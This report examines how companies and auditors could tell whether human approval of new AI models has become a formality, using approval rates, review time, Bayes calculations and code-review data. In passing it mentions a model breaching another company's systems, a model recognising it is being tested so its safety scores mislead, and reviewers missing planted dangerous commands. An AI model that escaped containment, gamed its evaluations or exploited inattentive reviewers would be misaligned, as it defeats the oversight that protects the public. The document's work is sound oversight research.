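# Observable signs that human approval of AI successors has become empty

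## What an approval gate is and when approval is empty

An approval gate is a point in an AI model's development that the model may pass only after named people agree. Companies that build the most capable models place these gates before public release, and some also place them before their own staff start using a model. The model under review is usually a successor, meaning a new AI model that a company builds, wholly or partly using AI systems, to replace or surpass an existing one. The approvers read an evidence file, which is everything they receive about the successor (test results, a risk assessment, incident reports, a recommendation), and then approve or refuse.

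Approval is empty if the reviewers would have given it whether or not the successor was safe, or if their refusal would have changed nothing. An empty approval leaves the same traces as a real one: a meeting, a file and a signature. The two differ in what would have happened with a worse model or a different verdict, which nobody can observe. A company or an auditor can instead look for signs, which are recorded quantities or events that are more likely if approval is empty than if it is not.

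### One successor at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has begun training a model to replace its current flagship. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the path of such a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests the successor in sandboxes, computing environments with restricted privileges and, under the present rules, no live internet access. The developers do not yet know how far they can rely on the model's alignment, its tendency to act as they intend, so they rely mainly on containment. OpenAI rebuilt these systems after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Smaller approvals already occur at this stage. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every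 research job that runs a model as an agent must have a link to an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The practice is new, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

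Internal deployment begins when OpenAI's employees use the successor for practical work, often before any public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the November post, employees can then give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring. Internal deployment is probably the most important gate for successors, because a model with access to the company's code can start work on the model that will replace it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that rules that take effect only at public release miss this step, and that the recent high-profile incidents involved models that no company had released. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer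 2026* (2026), a comparative assessment of AI companies, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

External deployment opens the successor to people and organisations outside the company.

The same successor can be acceptable at one gate and unacceptable at the next because its access changes from stage to stage. A model that would leak data if it had an internet connection may do no harm in a sealed sandbox. OpenAI's test is whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A successor is therefore flawed at a particular gate if competent reviewers with full information would refuse it there, given the safeguards that come with it.

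### Who gives the verdict

In a safety review at OpenAI, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), according to the November post. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may oversee them. Because "may" doesn't guarantee either step, an auditor will want to know which successors actually went to either body.

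OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main document on severe risks, divides responsibility for safeguards among three groups. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from several functions, recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs. OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees the decision. The SSC can also delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' Dutch news report *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. The SAG therefore has the most detailed view of the risk but only advises. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end leadership's ability to override the SAG.

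The framework applies at an earlier stage to more capable models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three tracked areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of them needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whatever the plans for release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level.

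These arrangements may not last. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that after the Hugging Face breach, the company said it was rewriting the document. An auditor of the gate should therefore check the roles against the version in force on the date of each decision.

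At Anthropic the corresponding document is the Responsible Scaling Policy, at version 3.3 since 26 May 2026. The company has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from its management. Under the policy changes that Anthropic (2026) lists, the Trust can request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, approves the choice of outside reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers let the Trust scrutinize a decision to go ahead, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes one case in which both the Trust and the board of directors must approve it. This applies when the decision rests partly on marginal risk (roughly, how much danger the model adds to what other companies' models already pose). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review before internal deployment. It also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's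 own AI model, so part of the evidence on Anthropic's models already comes from one of them.

Google DeepMind has extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation and misalignment, according to the Future of Life Institute. The extension affects what a review there has to examine. Who signs is a separate matter, which an auditor of that approval gate would have to establish first.

### Why the question arises now

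In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists from China and Western countries, issued a consensus statement on dangerous forms of AI development. Bodkin and colleagues quote the sentence in which the participants rule out AI systems that replicate or upgrade themselves unless people have given "explicit human approval" and helped. At the time, this seemed to guard against a distant possibility.

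By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported that AI wrote 75% or more of their new code, according to figures collected by Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic also reports that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026, and that AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of it. "Leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Because this definition includes human approval, every such task formally meets the IDAIS condition. But as Bodkin and colleagues observe, the definition does not require the human to understand what he or she approves.

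In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI writes that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Both positions depend on a distinction between AI research with people in charge and AI research without them. That distinction means little if the people in charge approve everything or cannot enforce a refusal.

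*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to describe the drift. It says that people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much people achieve. The paper also defines oversight capacity, which covers expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Capacity doesn't guarantee oversight, because a company with good tools and able reviewers may still skip the review to save money or time.

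Automation can narrow or widen the gap. AI systems leave extensive logs, and developers can monitor them continuously in ways that human employees would not accept. They can also take over routine work, which gives researchers more time to check. But automation can widen the gap because automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per day, all of which need review. Their results may be harder to follow, and people who no longer write the code lose the detailed knowledge that helped them spot mistakes. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential, since the next model may be a larger jump than the last. Chan and colleagues do not claim to know which effects will be larger, and propose metrics to find out.

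Suppose the number of experiments behind each successor triples, while the same six people at the approval gate spend the same number of hours reading the evidence file. The gap between the work done and the work they can check grows, even though they are as careful as before and no rule has changed.

### Two ways for approval to be empty, and three causes

The oversight gap is a matter of degree and concerns the whole research process, whereas empty approval concerns a particular decision. Two thought experiments define it. The first replaces a sound successor with a flawed one and keeps the reviewers, deadline and procedure the same. If the chance of approval stays the same, the verdict does not depend on the successor's safety. The second keeps the successor and reverses the verdict. If the company would do the same thing next, a refusal has no effect. Either result is enough to make the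 approval empty, because reviewers can protect people only if they can tell a safe model from a dangerous one and have the power to stop it.

Research on human oversight in other fields supports this division. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which draws on psychology, law and computer science, argues that overseers can intervene only if they can recognise when action is needed and have the control to carry it out. It warns of an "illusion of human control" where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

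A gate that has approved every successor so far is not necessarily empty, because the definition depends on whether reviewers would have refused a flawed one. Development teams that expect a hard review may fix faults before they submit anything. A successor that passes an empty gate may still be safe, but the approval did not contribute to its safety and is not evidence of it.

Lack of understanding is better treated as a cause of empty approval than as its definition. Bodkin and colleagues write that approval of AI-written output without comprehension "is meaningless", which seems too strong as a definition. A reviewer who could not explain a successor's training code might still separate good models from bad ones with reliable tests, much as a doctor can use a blood test without knowing its chemistry. But this depends on the tests being reliable, and AI systems increasingly help to write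 and run them.

There are three such causes, and they call for different remedies.

Reviewers who read the file carefully may still be unable to tell a flawed successor from a sound one, because the file lacks the information they need or they cannot interpret it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Employees saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Even careful reviewers could not have learned of these failures from those evaluations. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a capability threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

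Reviewers may also fail to look at information they have and could use, because they are short of time, trust the summary, or have come to expect a clean result. In Chan and colleagues' terms, they have the capacity for oversight but do not exercise it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He is describing daily research, not a release decision, but an evidence file depends on that research, and a committee at the end of the process cannot easily make up for the attention that was missing earlier.

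Finally, reviewers may see the flaw but be unable to stop the successor. Their verdict may be only advice, as the SAG's is under the 2025 framework. The company may already be using the model by the time they meet, or it may resubmit the same model until they agree. Leadership's power to override reviewers does not prove that refusals have no effect, since leadership may never use it, and OpenAI held back a model and paused training in 2026. An organisation chart is therefore not enough to tell whether refusals have any effect.

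If reviewers cannot tell whether a successor is safe, or do not check, their verdict does not depend on its safety. If they cannot stop the successor, their refusal has no effect. One of these problems can lead to another, because reviewers who expect to be overruled have less reason to prepare. Fixing one can still leave the others in place. For example, reviewers given more time still cannot judge safety if their tests measure the wrong thing, and even with better tests, the chief executive may be able to ignore their decision.

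### How much an approval is worth

A short formula shows what a verdict adds to what one knew before. It uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If 10% of the successors that reach a gate are flawed, the odds of a flaw are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. This starting share is the base rate. After an approval the odds become:

odds of a flaw after approval = odds before × P(approve | flawed) / P(approve | sound)

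Here P(approve | flawed) and P(approve | sound) are the probabilities that the reviewers approve a flawed successor and a sound one. The formula is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, which here is the approval.

Take a gate that approves 98% of sound successors and 30% of flawed ones. Its catch rate, the share of flawed successors that the reviewers detect, is 70%. The odds after approval are 1/9 × 0.30/0.98, or about 0.034, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.3%. Now take a gate that approves 98% of both kinds. The fraction equals 1, the odds do not move, and 10% of the approved successors are flawed, exactly as before the review. Counts for 1,000 successors, 100 of them flawed, make the comparison easier to see:

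| | Approves 30% of flawed successors | Approves 98% of flawed successors |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed successors approved | 30 | 98 |
| Sound successors approved | 882 | 882 |
| Share of flawed among approved | 3.3% | 10% |
| Flawed successors refused | 70 | 2 |
| Sound successors refused | 18 | 18 |
| Share of flawed among refused | 80% | 10% |

The lower rows show that the gate on the right refuses 20 successors, but its refusals are as uninformative as its approvals. A lottery that refused one successor in fifty would refuse the same number on average, so these refusals don't show that the process is strict, even though a company could present them that way. How informative an approval is depends on the ratio of the two approval probabilities. At 1 the approval is empty, and the further the ratio falls below 1, the more informative an approval is. The ratio does not depend on the base rate,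 so an auditor can judge a gate without knowing how many successors are flawed.

The calculation so far applies only if refused successors stay refused. Suppose the company goes ahead with half of them, chosen without regard to whether they are flawed. With the better gate, 35 more flawed successors and 9 more sound ones proceed. Of the 956 that go ahead, 65 are flawed, or 6.8%, and the review has lost about half of its benefit. If the company goes ahead with all of the refused successors, the flawed share returns to 10%, however good the reviewers' judgement was.

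The numbers are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. A company can estimate how often it approves sound successors from its ordinary records, provided that most of what it submits is sound. How often it approves flawed ones is the figure that matters most and the one that ordinary records show worst, because a flaw that the reviewers missed may not come to light for months, if at all. The signs are an indirect way to learn about that figure and about the effect of refusals:

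- Near-universal approval bears on whether the verdict depends on safety. Reviewers who approve almost everything will approve most flawed successors too, if any reach them.
- Shrinking review time bears on the same condition, and points towards reviewers who do not look.
- The absence of recorded dissent also bears mainly on whether the verdict depends on safety, since independent judges of a hard case should sometimes disagree. It can have another source in people who have learned that objections have no effect.
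- Reviewers who cannot predict how the successor will behave probably cannot tell a flawed one from a sound one, which again makes the verdict independent of safety.
- Rejections without effect bear directly on the other condition, whether a refusal changes what the company does.

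## Approval rates near one hundred percent

An approval rate is the number of approvals at a gate divided by the number of decisions. Both numbers depend on what the company chooses to record, and those choices can move the rate by tens of percentage points. An auditor should therefore start with the decision log, a dated list of everything submitted to the reviewers and the outcome of each submission.

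### What counts as one decision

Someone could stop an AI successor at many points. A company might count each training run, each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), each internal deployment or each release as one of them.

OpenAI's three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) suggest two or three approval decisions per successor, and training runs may add more. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Because the guideline applies to continuing a run, a single run could need several approvals.

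A long training run may produce hundreds of checkpoints, and if an engineer confirms each one, the log fills with approvals that nobody thought about. A checkpoint belongs in the log only if people decide about it separately, for example when they pick the one that the company's staff will use.

A workable rule is to count one decision each time people who could have refused give a verdict on one version of a successor, with one set of safeguards, for one change in its access or users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes one model offered under two names with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to customers in general and restricts Mythos 5.1 to those in its trusted access programmes. Approving both versions counts as two decisions under this rule, because a reviewer could sensibly approve one and refuse the other.

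When advisers and executives both give a verdict, the log should record both. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended against releasing a model and OpenAI's leadership released it anyway, a log of final verdicts would show an ordinary approval. The log should also record the date people first used the model, because an approval given after broad internal use began did not control that use.

A company that reverses an approval should record the reversal as a separate entry. When OpenAI paused internal access to its long-horizon model in July 2026, an earlier decision to allow that access had already let the model's flaws through. If a company overwrites such an approval with "paused", it deletes the record of having missed the flaws.

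### Verdicts between yes and no

Reviewers often give an answer between approval and refusal, such as approving a successor on conditions. The log should then state each condition and whether the company met it before going ahead. A condition that removes the model's internet access amounts to a refusal of the version submitted, but a request to tidy up the documentation next month doesn't change the successor, so that verdict is a plain approval.

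Reviewers may also ask for more evidence. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a software gate that can allow, hold or deny an AI agent's actions. During a hold, the agent can do nothing with outside effects, and an "unknown" result must never silently become permission for an irreversible, high-risk action. Ahn has not built or tested the system, but the rule suits a committee too. The entry should stay on hold until the reviewers give a second verdict, and the successor should get no new access in the meantime. If the company goes ahead without an answer, the log should record "proceeded without approval".

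Developers may withdraw a submission before the vote, so the log should begin at submission and give the reason for each withdrawal. A withdrawal is a sign that the approval process works if the team pulled the model because a reviewer privately warned that it would fail, but not if the team had a better model ready.

The following invented history shows how much these choices matter. Developers make ten submissions in a year for four successors. They submit two of the successors for training, internal deployment and release, and the other two for training and internal deployment only. The reviewers approve seven submissions as they stand. They approve one release on condition that the company removes a tool, and one internal deployment after the developers run another test. The developers withdraw the remaining submission, also for internal deployment, two days before the vote.

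| Counting rule | Approvals | Decisions | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases only | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Submissions that reached a final vote | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| All submissions, by final outcome | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| All submissions, approved as first submitted | 7 | 10 | 70% |
| As in the row above, plus 90 routine checkpoint approvals | 97 | 100 | 97% |

All five rates are correct. The 70% figure is the most useful for an auditor because it shows how often the process changed something, but it is also easy to manipulate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that measures of human oversight of AI are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. A committee that wants to look strict can attach trivial conditions or occasionally refuse a model for show. A company should set its counting rule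 before the year starts and publish the raw counts along with the rate.

### What a run of approvals can prove

Suppose the log is in order and shows 15 decisions, all approvals. Because the sample is small, the true refusal rate, meaning the share that the same reviewers would refuse in a very long series of similar submissions, could be well above zero.

If the true refusal rate is r and each decision is independent of the others, the chance of 15 approvals in a row is (1 − r)^15. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

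(1 − r)^15 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

If reviewers rejected more than about 18% of submissions, a run of 15 straight approvals would occur less than 5% of the time. At a 10% rejection rate, it would occur about 21% of the time, so the run is not good evidence against a rate of 10%.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n approvals and no refusals, the upper bound is roughly 3/n. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r when r is small. For 15 decisions it gives 20%, slightly above the exact 18%. For 100 decisions it gives 3%, which is almost exact. A company would need about 60 approvals in a row to bring the bound down to 5%, which would take five years at 12 decisions a year.

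Even this is optimistic, because real approval decisions are not independent. Consecutive versions of a model share training data and safeguards, and the same people review them. An auditor learns less from fifteen approvals of closely related models than from fifteen approvals of unrelated ones.

A low refusal rate can also be the right one. If reviewers never refuse a sound successor, the refusal rate is the base rate multiplied by the catch rate. With 20% of successors flawed and a gate that catches 80% of those, the reviewers refuse 16% of submissions, and 15 straight approvals happen with probability 0.84^15, or about 7%. With only 5% flawed, the same reviewers refuse 4%, and the probability rises to 0.96^15, about 54%. The table gives the chance of 15 straight approvals for other combinations:

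| Base rate | Gate catches 80% | Gate catches 30% | Gate catches nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 40% | 100% |
| 5% | 54% | 80% | 100% |
| 1% | 89% | 96% | 100% |

Suppose an auditor thinks a gate is equally likely to catch 80% of flawed successors or to approve everything. After 15 approvals in a row, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the gate approves everything at about 93% if 20% of successors are flawed, 65% if 5% are, and 53% if 1% are. In the last case, the auditor started at 50% and has learned almost nothing from the 15 approvals.

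Real reviewers also refuse some sound successors, so an unbroken run of approvals is less likely at a working gate. If they refuse 2% of the sound ones, the 54% in the table falls to about 40%. A perfect record is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of empty approval than the table suggests, though the base rate still matters far more.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes comparing how often people who supervise AI in software security override the machine with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is a fair test for someone who makes thousands of decisions. But a committee that makes only 15 decisions, with a base rate of 5%, has a better than even chance of failing the test even if it catches 80% of the candidates it should reject. At that base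 rate, it would have to approve 74 candidates in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. The number is 18 with a base rate of 20%, and 373 with a base rate of 1%.

Nobody knows what fraction of frontier models are flawed. Flaws discovered after approval give only a weak minimum. If two of the 15 approved successors later turn out to have been flawed, the reviewers missed both known flawed successors, but the 95% upper bound on their catch rate is still 78%. Planted faults avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows how many there are.

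### Screening before submission

The innocent explanation for a perfect approval rate is that developers fix or drop bad models before the reviewers see them. This is plausible, because a team that knows the criteria would rather test early and fix problems quietly than fail in front of the company's leadership. If developers start with 20 candidates, drop five for safety reasons and submit 15 good ones, the reviewers approve all 15, even though a quarter of the original candidates were stopped on safety grounds.

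The US court that authorises secret foreign-intelligence surveillance shows a similar pattern. It grants nearly all final applications, but its presiding judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of the matters submitted over three months had changed substantively after the court's inquiries.

A company that attributes its high approval rate to developers fixing or dropping weak candidates before submission should be able to prove it with a register of candidates. The register should list each model from the start of its training run, so that it includes models that were never submitted. For each candidate that was fixed or dropped, it should record the failed test, the date, any changes and the result of any retest. Entries must be made before submission, because a list compiled later for the auditor will tend to include whatever supports the company's explanation.

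Approval rates could be near one hundred percent because developers hold back models they expect reviewers to refuse. The recorded reasons for abandoning models help test this explanation. Developers abandon many models because they are too expensive to run or score badly on coding tests. If the register of abandoned models contains only cases like these, the developers were screening for quality, and the explanation fails. If it contains safety failures that match the approval criteria, the explanation gains support. The best evidence would be messages from the time in which a team decides to delay because it expects the reviewers to refuse. Those would show that the review influences developers even when the reviewers refuse nothing.

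Without such evidence, the credit may belong entirely to the developers. If they would have done the same work without the gate, the approval adds nothing. Developers who notice that reviewers approve everything may also relax their own checks under deadline pressure. The base rate of flawed submissions would then rise while the approval rate stayed at 100%.

A low base rate after screening can hide another problem, which Ghanem's model of paired checks helps to describe. Let b be the chance that a builder leaves a flaw in a given situation, and t the chance that a verifier misses it. Averaged over all situations, the chance that a flaw gets past both is:

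P(escape) = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the situations that are hard for the builder are also hard for the verifier. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. His own claim is about AI models that write code and check it, and he presents it as a hypothesis. But the formula applies to any two checks in a row, including a development team and a review committee.

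Say that 20 of 100 candidates are flawed. The developers' tests find 15 of these and the team drops them, leaving 85 submissions, of which five (about 6%) are flawed. Reviewers with an independent method that catches 80% of flawed candidates would stop four of the five. Reviewers who read only the developers' test results will approve all 85, including the five flawed ones, because the tests cannot detect those five. The company can still truthfully report that it screens carefully and that few of its submissions are flawed.

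Anyone reading the register should therefore also read a list of the tests the reviewers ran or commissioned themselves. If that list is empty, screening explains the approval rate but does not justify the approval.

### Permission prompts for AI agents

The best public data on approval rates concern much smaller decisions than approving a successor. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

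The approval rate may have risen because the agent made fewer bad proposals or because users became less careful, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time or as its tasks become more complex, because a decline can indicate growing acquiescence rather than a better agent. As Anthropic notes, most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them.

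Anthropic also measured how often people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

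The results call for some caution because the testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and because Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces manual approval. Still, low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were the same at the first prompt and the fiftieth. The study also shows that the approval rate reveals little about the quality of review. A rate of 97% would be compatible with excellent reviewers, but these reviewers missed six out of seven dangerous commands.

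The 97% approval rate covers only actions that triggered a permission prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the 97% excludes actions in those sessions. Since 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans have used the automated classifier by default, so a later approval rate will cover a different and smaller set of prompts.

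The 97% approval rate for prompts should not be applied to release decisions. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, often in the middle of other work, while a committee that meets once a month does not face that kind of fatigue. Most prompts are also harmless, whereas the share of flawed successors at a gate is unknown and could be much higher. The large number of prompts does make the estimated rate more precise. With 970 approvals in 1,000, the margin of error is about one percentage point, compared with 18 points for 15 approvals in 15.

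Rejection rates also seem to depend on what the reviewer is judging. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan, like a successor submitted for approval, is a larger unit that people can discuss. But rejecting a plan takes a few seconds and often means only that the user wants something else, while refusing a successor can lose a company months of work. The comparison gives some reason to prefer a few substantial decisions to many small ones, but it doesn't show how often a release committee should refuse.

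### What the public record can and cannot supply

Outsiders can count releases roughly. Anthropic released at least 12 models between August 2025 and 18 November 2026, or at least 14 if Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, which only approved customers can use, count separately from their Fable counterparts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) and *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) cover some of these models, and CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* covers the latest.

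A comparable count for OpenAI gives at least four models: one on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, two in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and one in Anthropic's comparison tests. Gaps in OpenAI's version numbers imply several more, so this count does not show that OpenAI releases fewer models than Anthropic.

OpenAI also had at least three publicly known holds in 2026. Besides the July pause in internal access, the company stopped its largest planned reinforcement learning run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August. After an incident on 20 September, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. All three holds came after something had gone wrong. Without the company's records, an outsider cannot tell whether reviewers refused a submission in any of these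 cases.

To calculate an approval rate, an outsider would need the number of successors submitted at each gate, including those that the company sent back, withdrew or refused. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes these numbers. Dividing releases by releases plus holds would not produce the rate. Released models have passed every gate, so a list of them contains only approvals, however strict the reviewers are. The holds mix decisions about access to a model with decisions about training runs, and companies have no general duty to announce a model that they dropped.

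## Shrinking review time

Each entry in a decision log is either an approval or a refusal, so even fifteen approvals in a row prove little. Review time is measured on a continuous scale, so a decline can become visible after only a few successors. It mainly helps show whether reviewers look at the evidence at all, since they can't judge parts of an evidence file that they had no time to open. Reviewers who read slowly can still misjudge a successor.

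### Calendar time, reviewer hours and evidence

"Review time" can mean three things. Calendar time runs from the submission of a successor to the verdict. Reviewer hours are the total hours that all reviewers spend on the evidence file. Dividing reviewer hours by the amount of evidence gives hours per unit of evidence, where the unit might be 10,000 words, a test result or an incident report.

Calendar time is the easiest to obtain and the least informative. A file can sit in an inbox for three weeks and get twenty minutes of attention on the evening before the meeting. Reviewer hours come closer to what an auditor wants to know, but they hide growth in the work, as these invented figures for three successors show:

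| | Successor A | Successor B | Successor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 20 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Reviewer hours | 40 | 48 | 60 |
| Length of evidence file | 60,000 words | 120,000 words | 240,000 words |
| Hours per 10,000 words | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The company could truthfully report that it spends more hours reviewing each new model, even though each page of the file on successor C got less than 40% of the time a page on successor A got. Hours per unit matter most because a flaw usually shows up in a particular result or passage, and the chance that somebody notices it depends on the time spent there.

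A company can also raise this ratio by leaving evidence out, or lower it by adding long appendices that an AI system wrote in minutes. The company should therefore fix a list of required contents in advance, and the auditor should count only those.

Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking two warning patterns among people who supervise AI agents. In the first, reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays constant. In the second, reviews do not get longer as the agent's work grows more complex. Both patterns suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, and in both they spend less time on each unit of evidence. The approval rate matters in the first pattern because reviews may also get shorter when reviewers reject bad submissions after the first failed test.

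Reviewers at a gate make few decisions, so an auditor needs to know how likely a decline in review times is to arise by chance. If review times have no trend, every order of n reviews is equally likely, and the chance that each one is shorter than the one before is 1/n!. This is 1 in 24 for four reviews and 1 in 120 for five. The calculation holds only if the auditor chose the series before looking at the times. Someone who searches a log of a hundred decisions for any four in declining order will almost certainly find some. The reviews should also concern similar decisions, since a minor update needs less time than a new flagship model.

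Mitchell and colleagues warn that timing people is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could reuse the data to judge performance, which would make the problem worse if they reward speed. Their paper recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

### A floor for reading

Reading speed sets a lower limit on the hours that a full review can take. Suppose an evidence file has 120,000 words, about as many as a 400-page book. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult, reading it once takes:

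120,000 / 240 = 500 minutes, or 8 hours 20 minutes

At 240 words a minute, a reviewer who logs two hours can read at most 28,800 words, or 24% of the file. A fast reader at 400 words a minute would cover 40% in two hours and need five hours for the whole file. The true share is probably lower in both cases, because technical text and tables take longer to read than ordinary prose and the logged hours may include meetings.

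Six reviewers with two hours each can read the whole file once if each takes a separate part. If each picked 24% of the pages at random, they would together cover about 81%, since the chance that all six skip a given page is 0.76^6, or 19%. But busy people tend to start with the summary and the recommendation. If all six read the same 28,800 words, 76% of the file remains unread.

A written list of who reads which part prevents this, but reviewers can then miss problems that only show when parts are read together. One chapter might report a reassuring score on a safety test, while another mentions that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Someone has to read both to see that the score may be worthless.

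A reviewer who logs fewer hours than the floor cannot have read the whole file, but one who logs more may still have skipped parts of it or padded the log. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking whether reviewers request more information when the stakes rise, since "a reviewer who stops asking questions has likely stopped reviewing". A comprehension audit can test whether reviewers understood what they read.

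### Evidence from code review

Software projects leave public records of how much attention people give to each piece of work. In code review, a programmer checks a colleague's proposed change, known as a pull request, before it becomes part of the program.

Bodkin and colleagues analysed leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects produced more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. The rate was far lower for what they call automated fleet accounts. Like hours per unit of evidence, comments per line divides a trace of attention by the amount of work. It can fall because AI systems produce more lines, even if reviewers write as many comments as before. Comments are also an imperfect trace of attention, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave none.

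Cursory approval is older than AI agents. Voss's *The Merge Is the Signature* describes a study of five large software projects, presented in 2024 at ICSME, a software maintenance conference. Reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a single comment. The "LGTM smell", or superficial approval (from "looks good to me"), was about three and a half times as common in these reviews as in those with comments. People wrote much of that code by hand. Observers would therefore need to compare a low comment rate at an AI company today with the same company's earlier rate before blaming AI for it.

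The study also found that approvals without comments were followed by more late commits, which are changes developers make after the reviewer has approved. A deployed successor can also differ from the version reviewers approved if the company tests one checkpoint and deploys another. The company should therefore log reviewer hours separately for each version and start a new count after any substantial change.

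Total hours of code review may be rising even as attention per line falls. Voss cites a vendor's survey in which the median respondent spent 11.4 hours a week reviewing AI-generated code and 9.8 hours writing new code. At the end of 2024, writing had taken roughly four hours more than reviewing. The 2,847 respondents came from the vendor's newsletters and client networks, so they may not be typical.

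The volume of code could easily outgrow such an increase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. A programmer who used to review code for five hours a week would need forty to give each line as much attention as before. Lines of code are a crude measure of work, and some need little scrutiny, but human review is unlikely to have kept pace.

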